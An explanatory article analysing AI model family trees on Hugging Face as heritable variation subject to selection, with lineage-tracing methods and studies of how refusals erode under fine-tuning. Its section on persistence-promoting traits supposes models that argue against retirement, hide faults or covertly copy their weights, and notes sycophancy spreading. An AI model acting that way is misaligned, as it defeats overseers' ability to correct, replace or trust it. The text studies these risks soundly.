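# Model lineages, fine-tuned derivatives and distillation as heritable variation among AI systems

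## What does it mean to say that AI models inherit, vary and are selected?

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, hosted more than three million by 2026, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes most of them as modified versions of a few originals. Models therefore have parents, offspring and family trees, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether they also evolve. If some models leave more descendants than others because of how they behave, that behaviour will become more common, even if nobody intended it. This would matter most for behaviour that keeps a model in use when its users would be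 better off without it.

### One model and its descendants

Suppose a company builds a language model called Heron. Heron consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a repeated process in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the company feeds Heron billions or trillions of examples of text over weeks or months. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is called a base model. It has been trained from scratch on a large body of data, and people make other models from it.

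Base models continue text fluently but make poor assistants, so the company trains Heron further on a much smaller set of example conversations. This step, called fine-tuning, produces Heron-Chat. Heron-Chat is a first-generation derivative, meaning a model made by changing the weights of an existing one. The company then publishes the weights of both, making them open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify.

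A hospital group downloads Heron-Chat to draft discharge letters. Its engineers leave the billions of original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them. The result, Heron-Clinic, is a second-generation derivative. A volunteer then merges the adapter into the original weights and quantizes the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to publish such versions for users with limited computing power. The laptop version is a third-generation derivative of Heron and probably still writes much like it.

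Merging and distillation complicate the tree. Merging combines several trained models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. Somebody could merge Heron-Clinic with a legal derivative of Heron-Chat to produce a child with two parents. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A rival firm might collect Heron-Chat's answers to several thousand questions and train its own model, Plover, to imitate them. Plover need not share any weights with Heron. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, and that the method can spread abilities even from models whose weights are secret.

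Heron and everything descended from it, through weights or through training on outputs, form a lineage. Heron-Clinic inherited traits vertically, from its parent's weights, while Plover inherited them horizontally, from a model outside its own line of descent. Public records cover vertical inheritance better. On Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the pages that describe each model, a developer can name the parent and list the relation as finetune, adapter, quantized or merge, but not as distillation. The recorded trees can still be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps one in which an IBM base model has 146 derivatives.

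### Lewontin's three conditions

Evolution by natural selection requires more than a family tree. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, which *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes in full. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). The conditions don't mention genes, so anything that meets them qualifies. Lewontin's 1985 restatement also dropped the reference to phenotypes, the observable traits of an organism.

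Variation among models is easy to find. The hospital and the law firm train Heron-Chat on different texts for different purposes, and their models end up behaving differently. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), however, argues that modern AI lacks heritable variation, because a single large model cannot generate any and a population of models that all minimise the same error on the same data will converge. The convergence argument is somewhat persuasive for leading developers, who draw on much the same internet text and compete on the same tests. It is weaker for open-weight models, because thousands of people adapt them using different data and with different aims.

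Offspring models resemble their parents in many ways, because a copied file is identical to the original and a fine-tuned model starts from all of its parent's weights. *Darwin's LLMs*, an essay by bturtel, concludes that models pass on most of their traits "unless fine-tuning overwrites them". But selection requires heritability, which is narrower than resemblance. Heritability is the degree to which differences between parent models predict differences between their descendants. Suppose a model called Heron flatters its users more than a model called Plover does. If Heron's derivatives also flatter more than Plover's, the trait is heritable. If everyone who fine-tunes either model trains the flattery away, its heritability is zero, no matter how many weights the parents and children share.

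Lewontin's 1970 wording also requires success itself to be heritable, meaning that models with many derivatives tend to produce derivatives that also have many. A base model with a hundred derivatives has not passed on its success if nobody ever builds on any of them.

Differential reproduction is the most visible of the three Darwinian conditions. The most popular language models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads and the least popular have none, as bturtel points out. But a download is only a chance to reproduce, and what should count as reproduction is partly a matter of choice. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) counts fine-tuning, distillation and the training of a successor model. He proves that a population of models meets the Darwinian conditions if descendants inherit substantial structure from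 their parents, lineages vary through changes to that structure, and a lineage's chance of being a parent rises with its success in deployment. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which still have to be tested empirically.

Authors also disagree about how to define fitness. Dalla Riva equates it with performance across many benchmark tasks. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) defines it as the computing power that people allocate to a program's descendants. Here it is more useful to define a model's fitness broadly, as how much it contributes to later models through derivatives, students, copies or text that ends up in their training data. If fitness meant benchmark performance, selection would favour performance by definition, and nobody could discover that it also favours something else.

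Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich observe that ordinary products in a market meet them, because products vary, new ones descend from older ones, and consumers' purchases drive some lines extinct while others flourish. The conditions can be met whether the selection is planned, as in dog breeding, or unplanned, as in a drought. So a system that meets them is undergoing some selection, but this tells us almost nothing about which traits are favoured or how dangerous the selection is. Researchers disagree sharply on those questions, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, call for immediate regulation.

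### Training a model and copying it

Traits can become common among models by two routes. One is gradient descent, the standard method of training, which works on a single model. The developer chooses a training objective, usually a measure of error called the loss. For each batch of examples the algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

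$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. After enough steps, the model behaves differently than it did at the start, and the change follows whatever the objective happens to reward.

The other route is differential replication, which changes a population of models because people copy some members more than others. It need not change any individual model. Suppose 10 models out of 100 have a habit of ending each answer with an offer of further help. Developers build three derivatives from each of those 10 and one from each of the other 90, every derivative matches its parent in having or lacking the habit, and the old models go out of use. The next generation has 120 models, 30 of them with the habit, so its share rises from 10% to 25%. One generation later it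 is 50%, and after that 75%. Nobody trained any model towards the habit, and the developers may never have noticed it. Its share grew because they preferred, for whatever reason, the models that had it.

Dalla Riva compares training a single model to the development of an organism and distinguishes it from selection, which acts afterwards on whole trained models and their lineages.

The two also differ in speed, and selection can be the slower one. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) model individuals who inherit a probability of choosing one action over another. The environment randomly determines, with fixed odds, which action lets them reproduce, and lineages grow fastest when their probability matches those odds. With inherited behaviours fixed, selection alone can only spread individuals who already have the best behaviour, which can take arbitrarily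 long if they start out rare. When individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, adaptation no longer depends on those rare individuals. Lo and Zhao call this process Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

AI models are Lamarckian in this sense. The hospital's fine-tuning changes the starting point for models derived from Heron-Clinic, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles built at the forge. A developer can therefore train in a desired trait within a few days instead of waiting for generations of copying. Selection is most likely to matter for traits that no one is training for or against.

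AI models may also come to resemble their parents less reliably than animals do. Harris contrasts DNA mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible, with the redesigns an advanced AI might make, which could leave a descendant with little in common with its parent. Changes that large would weaken heredity, and therefore selection on any particular trait, unless the parent model designed its own traits into its successor.

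### Traits that help a model persist

A persistence-promoting trait is a disposition that makes a model or its lineage more likely to keep being run, copied or built on. This definition covers at least three different kinds of trait.

Models are selected most obviously for usefulness, as products are in a healthy market. The hospital keeps Heron-Clinic because it writes good letters, and a developer building hospital software will start from it for the same reason.

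Attachment and dependence also keep models in use. People may return to a model because they have grown fond of it or are no longer used to managing without it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. They also cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Customers do not always distinguish attachment or dependence from usefulness. According to *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a model "reproduces" when a pleased customer buys the next version. The post says this creates incentives towards both usefulness and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when they are wrong.

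Resistance to replacement covers behaviour that makes a model harder to switch off or replace. A model might argue against its own retirement, hide faults that would lead its developer to withdraw it, or copy its weights to another machine. bturtel imagines a model that incidentally learns to "back itself up" covertly during one of developers' millions of experiments. This is conjecture, and bturtel offers no case of it.

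One way to tell the three apart is by what users do when they know a clearly better model is available. They drop a model that was merely useful, but they keep one they are attached to, or give it up late and unhappily. If a model resists replacement, they may try to drop it and fail.

None of these traits requires a desire to persist. Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders' taste fully explains the cocker spaniel's floppy ears and soft fur, so describing the spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders into copying them is gratuitous, though not strictly false. The ears helped the breed persist without any spaniel wanting them to. In the same way, a chatbot's warm manner could spread through a population of models without any of them representing its own survival as a goal. Finding that today's models have no wish to survive would therefore not show that persistence-promoting traits aren't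 spreading, and the spread of such a trait would not be evidence of a wish to survive. The separate argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself is about how a single system reasons and doesn't require a population.

### The hypothesis in five premises

The claim that selection could favour persistence-promoting traits among AI models, which Dan Hendrycks has pressed furthest by predicting selfish AI systems, breaks down into five premises:

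1. Models vary in the relevant traits.
2. The variation is inherited: differences between parent models predict differences between their descendants.
3. Some models leave many more descendants than others.
4. Persistence-promoting traits are among the causes of that success.
5. The result goes beyond what any one training run would produce.

Lewontin's conditions, applied to AI models, are that models vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. These conditions apply to particular traits, so they could hold for writing style but fail for resistance to replacement, if fine-tuning reliably erased that resistance or no model had it to start with.

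The fourth premise is causal, so a correlation would not establish it. A model may have hundreds of derivatives because it came out early, has a permissive licence or carries a famous company's name. Its other traits will then spread too, including those that did not contribute to its success. In the example of the 100 models, developers might have chosen those 10 for their habit of offering further help, or simply because they were free.

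The fifth premise separates the hypothesis from the more familiar worry about badly chosen training objectives. Suppose a company trains each new version of Heron to maximise its users' approval, and each version is sycophantic. The trait is then common, heritable and perhaps good for sales, but gradient descent on a single objective explains all of it, and the remedy is to change the objective. Selection among models adds to the explanation only if copying and discarding models over several generations makes a trait more common or stronger than training any single model would have. In that case, a developer could inspect every training objective in the lineage, find nothing wrong, and still end up with the trait.

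## What do the family trees of AI models look like?

To test whether selection is shaping AI models, researchers first need to know which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, is the largest attempt to trace these lineages. It uses data on all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time.

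Laufer and colleagues took each model's ancestry from what its developer had declared. Developers declare a model's parent with a tag in its metadata, a short block of structured text that also lists details such as the model's licence, task and supported languages. The researchers downloaded all the metadata and linked each tagged model to the parent named in its tag. They also downloaded the model cards, which 67% of the models have.

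### Wide, shallow trees

The IBM family, a base model and its 146 derivatives, shows how unevenly derivatives are distributed among models. The base model has 18 children: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the fine-tunes.

Most fine-tunes are close to the root of their tree. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild and 10,965 that run one generation further. Each fine-tune in this count has a single parent, so about 79% come from a model that is not itself a recorded fine-tune. The data also contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, or roughly 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. This average is high because some parents have well over a thousand children.

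A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but many of the trees consist mainly of one popular model and its many direct descendants. The ten largest trees grew slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, following an S-curve like the one often seen in the spread of new products.

Selection has few generations to act over in a shallow tree. In the 100-model example, a habit needed three generations of copying to rise from 10% to 75%, but about four in five recorded fine-tunes have only one generation behind them. The real trees are probably deeper than the recorded ones, because developers forget to add tags and each new base model starts a new tree even if it draws heavily on the same company's previous one. Laufer and colleagues treat even two sizes of the same Qwen release, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as separate families.

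### What changes between parent and child

Parent and child models have different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded inheritances. To see whether these changes have a direction, Laufer and colleagues compared the 20 most common licences in pairs. They found a usual direction of change for 140 pairs. For instance, Meta's Llama 3 licence changes to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence more often than the reverse. They then looked for the ordering of the 20 licences that fits the most of these directions, and the best one fits 132. If the directions were random, even the best ordering would fit far fewer.

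The ordering starts mostly with company licences that restrict how people may use a model and ends with permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open. This is odd because some restrictive licences, including Google's Gemma licence, require developers to pass their terms on. Yet when derivatives of Gemma models change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of being sued. Carelessness would produce the same pattern if people pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent model's.

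Tasks change more often, in 23% of inheritances. Of those changes, 95% fit one ordering, which runs roughly from feature extraction (turning an input into numbers for other programs to use) through translation and text generation to classification.

Large base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list one or a handful, usually including English. Because a model can support several languages, the researchers measured the change from parent to child as the share of their combined languages that only one of them lists. If the parent lists French, German and English and the child lists German, English and Spanish, they have two of four languages in common, so the change is one half.

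The average parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labeled as automatically generated.

### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata as a whole. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, with a higher number for terms that appear often in that model's metadata and rarely elsewhere. The similarity of two models $a$ and $b$ is then the cosine of the angle between their lists $v_a$ and $v_b$:

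$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\lVert v_a \rVert \, \lVert v_b \rVert}$$

The similarity score is 0 if two models have no terms in common and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, and the similarity decreased with the number of generations and links between them. But siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Five other measures, some of them based on the model cards, gave the same general pattern.

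Random copying errors would do the opposite, making siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose Heron has ten traits, and each child has a 20% chance of changing each trait to a value picked at random from a very large set. On average, a child shares eight traits with Heron. Two children both keep a given trait with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they share about 6.4 traits with each other.

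Now suppose every fine-tuner makes the same three changes to Heron by restricting it to English, releasing it under an Apache licence and using a template for the model card. Each of the other seven traits has a 10% chance of changing in each child. A child now shares an average of 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 traits with Heron. Two siblings share the three new traits plus an average of 7 × 0.81 = 5.67 of the others, or about 8.7 in total. Siblings resemble each other more than they resemble Heron because they share the same three changes.

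The shared changes also have to be common. Let $m$ be the probability that a child changes a given trait, and let $q$ be the probability that two children who both change it end up with the same new value. If the children change independently, a child matches its parent with probability $1-m$, and two siblings match with probability $(1-m)^2 + m^2 q$. The siblings match more often only if

$$q > \frac{1-m}{m}$$

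Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, $m$ must be above one half. So some traits must change in most of the children, usually to the same value, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe mutation as fast and directed.

Licences and tasks change in far fewer than half of all inheritances, so their average rates of change are too low to produce the sibling result. That result must come from other parts of the metadata, or from the largest families, which supply most of the sibling pairs and may have higher rates of change.

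There are also two more mundane explanations. Every recorded fine-tune has a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. This makes siblings look more alike unless the comparison leaves those tags out. One person may also have uploaded hundreds of nearly identical models. This does happen, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open models, attributes an outlier in its count of derivatives for June 2024 mostly to spam.

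Even if fine-tuners all change models in the same direction, that would be transmission bias, not selection. If most of them replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, permissive licences will spread even when every model has the same number of offspring. The drifts are therefore evidence of how developers change models, but not yet of which models they prefer to copy.

### Documentation is a poor substitute for genes

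The study's main weakness is that it uses metadata and model cards in place of genes. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that none of these texts is a perfect analogue of DNA. If the hospital's engineers tested Heron-Clinic only in English, they might list it as an English model. The study would then record a lost language, even though the French it got from Heron is still in the weights. Somebody could also train a model to flatter its users without changing its tags, and the study would record no change.

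So the study measures the inheritance of descriptions. Measuring the heritability of behaviour requires experiments on the models themselves, and researchers can use the family trees to choose which models to compare.

### Inferring descent from the weights

The family trees have large gaps. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and nobody checks the parent tags that do exist. Their tool looks for evidence of descent in the models' weights.

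Researchers can identify a model's parent by comparing weights, because fine-tuned models and other derivatives keep most of their parent's weights almost unchanged. Two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they have the same architecture, because training starts from random numbers. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantized copy of Mistral-7B with the original, the cosine similarity of their weights was 0.998. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, it was 0.003.

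Other measures distinguish related models from unrelated ones less clearly. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

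Their tool combines four such measures and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In a test on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, it picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, and the false-alarm count excludes wrong parents from the right family, which are the hardest to rule out. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers.

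Merged models have several parents, and the tool can often work out how much each one contributed. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a sample $y$ of the merged model's weights is approximately a weighted sum of samples $x_i$ from the parents, with shares $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. Fitting the shares directly fails, because the parents usually descend from one base model and are nearly identical. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base model's sample $x_0$ from everything:

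$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \,(x_i - x_0)$$

What remains is the change that each parent's fine-tuning made, and different fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in very different directions. The creator of Monarch-7B had published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three parents, and the fit gave 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The tool only works if it is given the right candidates. If the list includes grandparents but not the true parent, the tool spreads the shares across the ancestors.

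An owner who wants to prove that a rival stole a model can offer more evidence than a stranger can collect. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for a trusted authority that holds the weights of both models, the parent's weights from before its training, and a set of probe questions. The authority takes the difference between parent and child and adds it to the parent's initial weights:

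$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

The result is a third model, meant to represent what the child lost or altered in fine-tuning. All three models answer the probe questions, and a small trained network scores how well the child's answers and the third model's answers together account for the parent's. The test detected 97% of true relationships in a family of Llama models and 99% in a family of Qwen models, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1%.

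Shang and colleagues also measured how resemblance fades across generations. In families of small image classifiers, the typical score was 0.83 to 0.88 between parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 across two generations and 0.39 to 0.45 across three. Unrelated pairs mostly scored below 0.2. This decline is closer to ordinary biological inheritance than the metadata results are, although the score compares models with their ancestors, not their siblings.

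Knowing that two models are related does not settle which came first, since the distance from Heron to Heron-Chat is the same in both directions. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction without looking at the weights at all. They use the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the examples it trained on, and that its children inherit this. For a possible parent $f$, a model $m$ and a task $\tau$, they calculate

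$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \frac{1}{|P_\tau|} \sum_{(x,y) \in P_\tau} \big( S_m(x,y) - S_f(x,y) \big)$$

Here $P_\tau$ is a set of examples of the task, and $S_m(x,y)$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that $m$ gives to the answer $y$ when the input is $x$. If $f$ is the parent of $m$, $\delta$ should be large for the task that $m$ learned last and near zero for the rest. If $f$ is a grandparent, $\delta$ will be large for two tasks, and if $f$ is a descendant of $m$, at least one value will be negative. A standard algorithm then picks the tree that fits these scores best overall.

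The method identified 74% of parents in 25 small trees the researchers had built when it could use the original training examples, and 56% when it had only similar ones. Guessing would identify about one in six. The method also requires knowing the root of the tree and every task used in training, and the family must have no missing members and no merged models. Few real families meet all of those conditions. When the weights are available, simply measuring the distance between models' weights works much better. This recovered every link in all 25 trees, though it didn't show which model in each link was the parent.

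Some published accuracy figures rely on the self-reporting by developers that the methods are supposed to replace. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) grades its test against developers' own tags, so a method that correctly contradicted a wrong tag would be marked wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir instead used developers' technical reports and release notes, which are better but limit the test to well-documented models.

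Comparing weights can't show that one model was distilled from another, because the student need not share any weights with its teacher. For image classifiers, Shang and colleagues distilled the suspected student back into a model with the original's architecture, then tested that model instead. This method identified 76% of the most accurate students and 36% of the least accurate. They call the 76% rate almost perfect detection, but it misses about a quarter of the most accurate students.

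### Which base models developers build on

Hugging Face has grown by more than 60% since Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, but most of its models are rarely downloaded. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, citing a Hugging Face report from August 2026, says in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

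Developers now build on Alibaba's Qwen models more than on any others. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta's models, which had about 58,000. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and Hugging Face's next report, from the end of November, counted more than 170,000, according to the news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Hugging Face最新报告*. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of over 300,000. Alibaba may be including models on other sites or using a broader definition of a derivative.

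Lambert and Brand tracked which companies' models new derivatives come from, and found that the leader changed quickly. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's reached 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Before that, European models, chiefly those of the French company Mistral, had the largest share. These percentages cover only derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models, and exclude derivatives with five downloads or fewer and versions merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. They also exclude image generators, one of which, FLUX.1-dev, had more children than any other model in the 2025 snapshot.

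These figures group models by brand, and one brand can include many lineages. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, according to Fortune, and many of them are separately trained base models. The 170,000 Qwen derivatives therefore have many different ancestors and need not share any trait inherited from a single one. Convenience also strongly influences which models developers build on. Lambert and Brand credit the earlier popularity of Llama 3 to its licence and range of sizes, and they explain Qwen's lead in similar terms. A model's manner or values could therefore spread with Qwen even if they did not contribute to its popularity.

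Other companies add to the concentration through the models they choose to adapt. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese models.

Intermediaries do much of the copying. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found a growing layer of groups that quantize, adapt and repackage other people's base models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen's own account. Intermediaries influence which models are easy to run on a laptop, and so which ones people are likely to make new models from.

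Downloads are an unreliable measure of that chance. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software keeps fetching certain old models that hardly anyone uses. So for many of their results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Measuring fitness by raw downloads would make those old models seem fitter than they are.

### Closed laboratories

Outsiders know far less about the descent of models that companies offer only through a chatbot or programming interface, keeping the weights, code and training data secret. The public record consists mostly of names, version numbers, release dates and whatever the company chooses to publish about training. Version numbers show the order of release but not which model descends from which. Heron 3 could be Heron 2 with further training, a new base model trained partly on Heron 2's outputs, or a new model that shares little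 with Heron 2 except the name.

Outsiders cannot compare the weights of closed models. The method of Ogawa and colleagues could in principle work on a closed model if its interface returned log-probabilities, but the investigator would still need to know what the company had trained it on. The most important gap is the lack of information about unreleased models. A company may train many candidates and release one, and without knowing how the rejected ones behaved, outsiders cannot tell which traits the company was selecting for.

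## Which behaviours survive when a model's weights are modified?

Comparing two models' weights can show that one descends from the other, but not that they behave alike. The common ways of making a derivative also affect the parent's weights differently. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, an adapter leaves them unchanged, and quantization rounds them. A merged model may match none of its parents.

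### Measuring heritability

Biologists estimate heritability by plotting offspring against their parents and fitting a straight line. The same method works for models. Let $x_i$ be a parent's score on some behaviour and $y_i$ the average score of its derivatives:

$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i, \qquad b = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The slope $b$ estimates heritability, and $e_i$ is the residual. For a model merged equally from two parents, $x_i$ is the average of the parents' scores.

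Suppose four chat models flatter their users in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of test conversations, and their derivatives do so in 15%, 17%, 21% and 27%. The parents average 25% and the derivatives 20%. Multiplying each parent's difference from the parent average by its derivatives' difference from the derivative average gives 75, 15, 5 and 105, which add up to 200. The parents' squared differences add up to 500, so the slope of the regression line predicting derivatives from parents is 200/500 = 0.4. If one parent's flattery rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, its derivatives' rate should be about 4 points higher. If the same slope held in the next generation, 1.6 points of the difference would remain.

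Flattery also fell by five points on average, which is transmission bias. This bias can be large even when the slope is 1. If every fine-tuner cut a model's refusal rate by exactly 20 points, the models would refuse far less, but the most cautious parents would still have the most cautious offspring. Most experiments on safety training report only the average fall, and they test only two or three parents, too few to give a useful slope.

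Errors in the parents' scores pull the slope towards zero, and random differences among derivatives make it uncertain. Those differences can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. At one point in training, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five runs.

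### Resemblance without inheritance

Shared fine-tuning habits could produce a steep slope even if the weights did not carry the trait. Suppose Heron's users all fine-tune on a popular set of gushing conversations, while Plover's users prefer a terse one. Heron's derivatives will flatter more than Plover's, regardless of what was in Heron's weights. If Heron's developer also used the gushing set, Heron and its derivatives will match because they share that training data. Shared tools, such as a default conversation template, can have a similar effect. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports one-directional changes, which suggest that fine-tuners do share such habits.

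In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) sought to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, much as biologists separate inheritance from upbringing by moving eggs between nests. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions, with three random seeds per combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. Each score is the difference between a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with the biasing element, scaled from −1 to 1.

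The fine-tuned models grouped more by base model than by fine-tuning data. A silhouette score is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 for groups with the same base model, 0.028 for groups with the same fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is low, and the groups overlap heavily. Derivatives that other people had made from Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. Each comparison involves only two base models, and the first pair, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture as well as in training text.

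On a measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the untuned OLMo and T5 scored almost the same, at 0.04 and −0.03. Their original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, and most of the models that Itzhak and colleagues made had scores with the same sign as the original fine-tuned version of their base model, even after training on the other family's data. The base models had apparently passed on a difference that did not appear in their own scores. Comparing sibling models would reveal this difference, but a regression on the parents' scores would miss it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found a related effect in models trained on other models' outputs, where a trait could disappear from a model's text while a probe of its internal activity still detected it.

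### Refusals after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have tracked this behaviour from parent to derivative more closely than any other. Fraser and colleagues trained adapters for two small models on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They then sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests, and every derivative fulfilled substantially more of them than its parent did. The adapters left the parent's weights unchanged, so removing an adapter would restore the refusals.

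New material seems to damage safety training more than the process of further training does. Far more of the safety training survived when the model was trained on answers it had generated itself instead of human-written ones. After one pass through one of the datasets, the model was safer than it had been before the further training.

Even harmless training material on a narrow subject can weaken a model's safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), adapters trained on school maths problems did so substantially, though less than adapters trained on harmful material. But the adapters in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) did not consistently make models more or less safe, and the result depended on the type of adapter and on the base model. Google's Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama was the most robust. If that holds up, model families differ in how well their safety training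 survives modification, and this robustness could itself be a heritable trait.

Researchers made all of these derivatives for their experiments. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead tests derivatives published on Hugging Face. For the Llama-3.2-1B family, it reports an average safety loss of 4.9 percentage points relative to Meta's chat version. That average includes Meta's untuned base model, which is the chat version's parent, not its derivative. Without it, the other seven models lost 3.1 points on average. One model accounts for about two-thirds of that loss, and another became safer by 6.2 points. The same seven lost about 9 points on knowledge and reasoning, so safety was not the most fragile trait. Among derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, average safety did not fall. The sample is small and favours well-documented models, but it suggests that published derivatives vary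 more than the controlled experiments imply.

### Why safety training wears off

One explanation is that models tend to spring back towards what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of further training disturbs it:

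$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining data and the safety data, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are how much worse the model fits each of them after the disturbance. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, the disturbance worsens the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes an ideal compressor and a particular statistical distribution of the data, so the exact ratio is not a realistic prediction.

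Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They fine-tuned base models in three stages, saved a checkpoint after each, and trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers. But some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to imitate.

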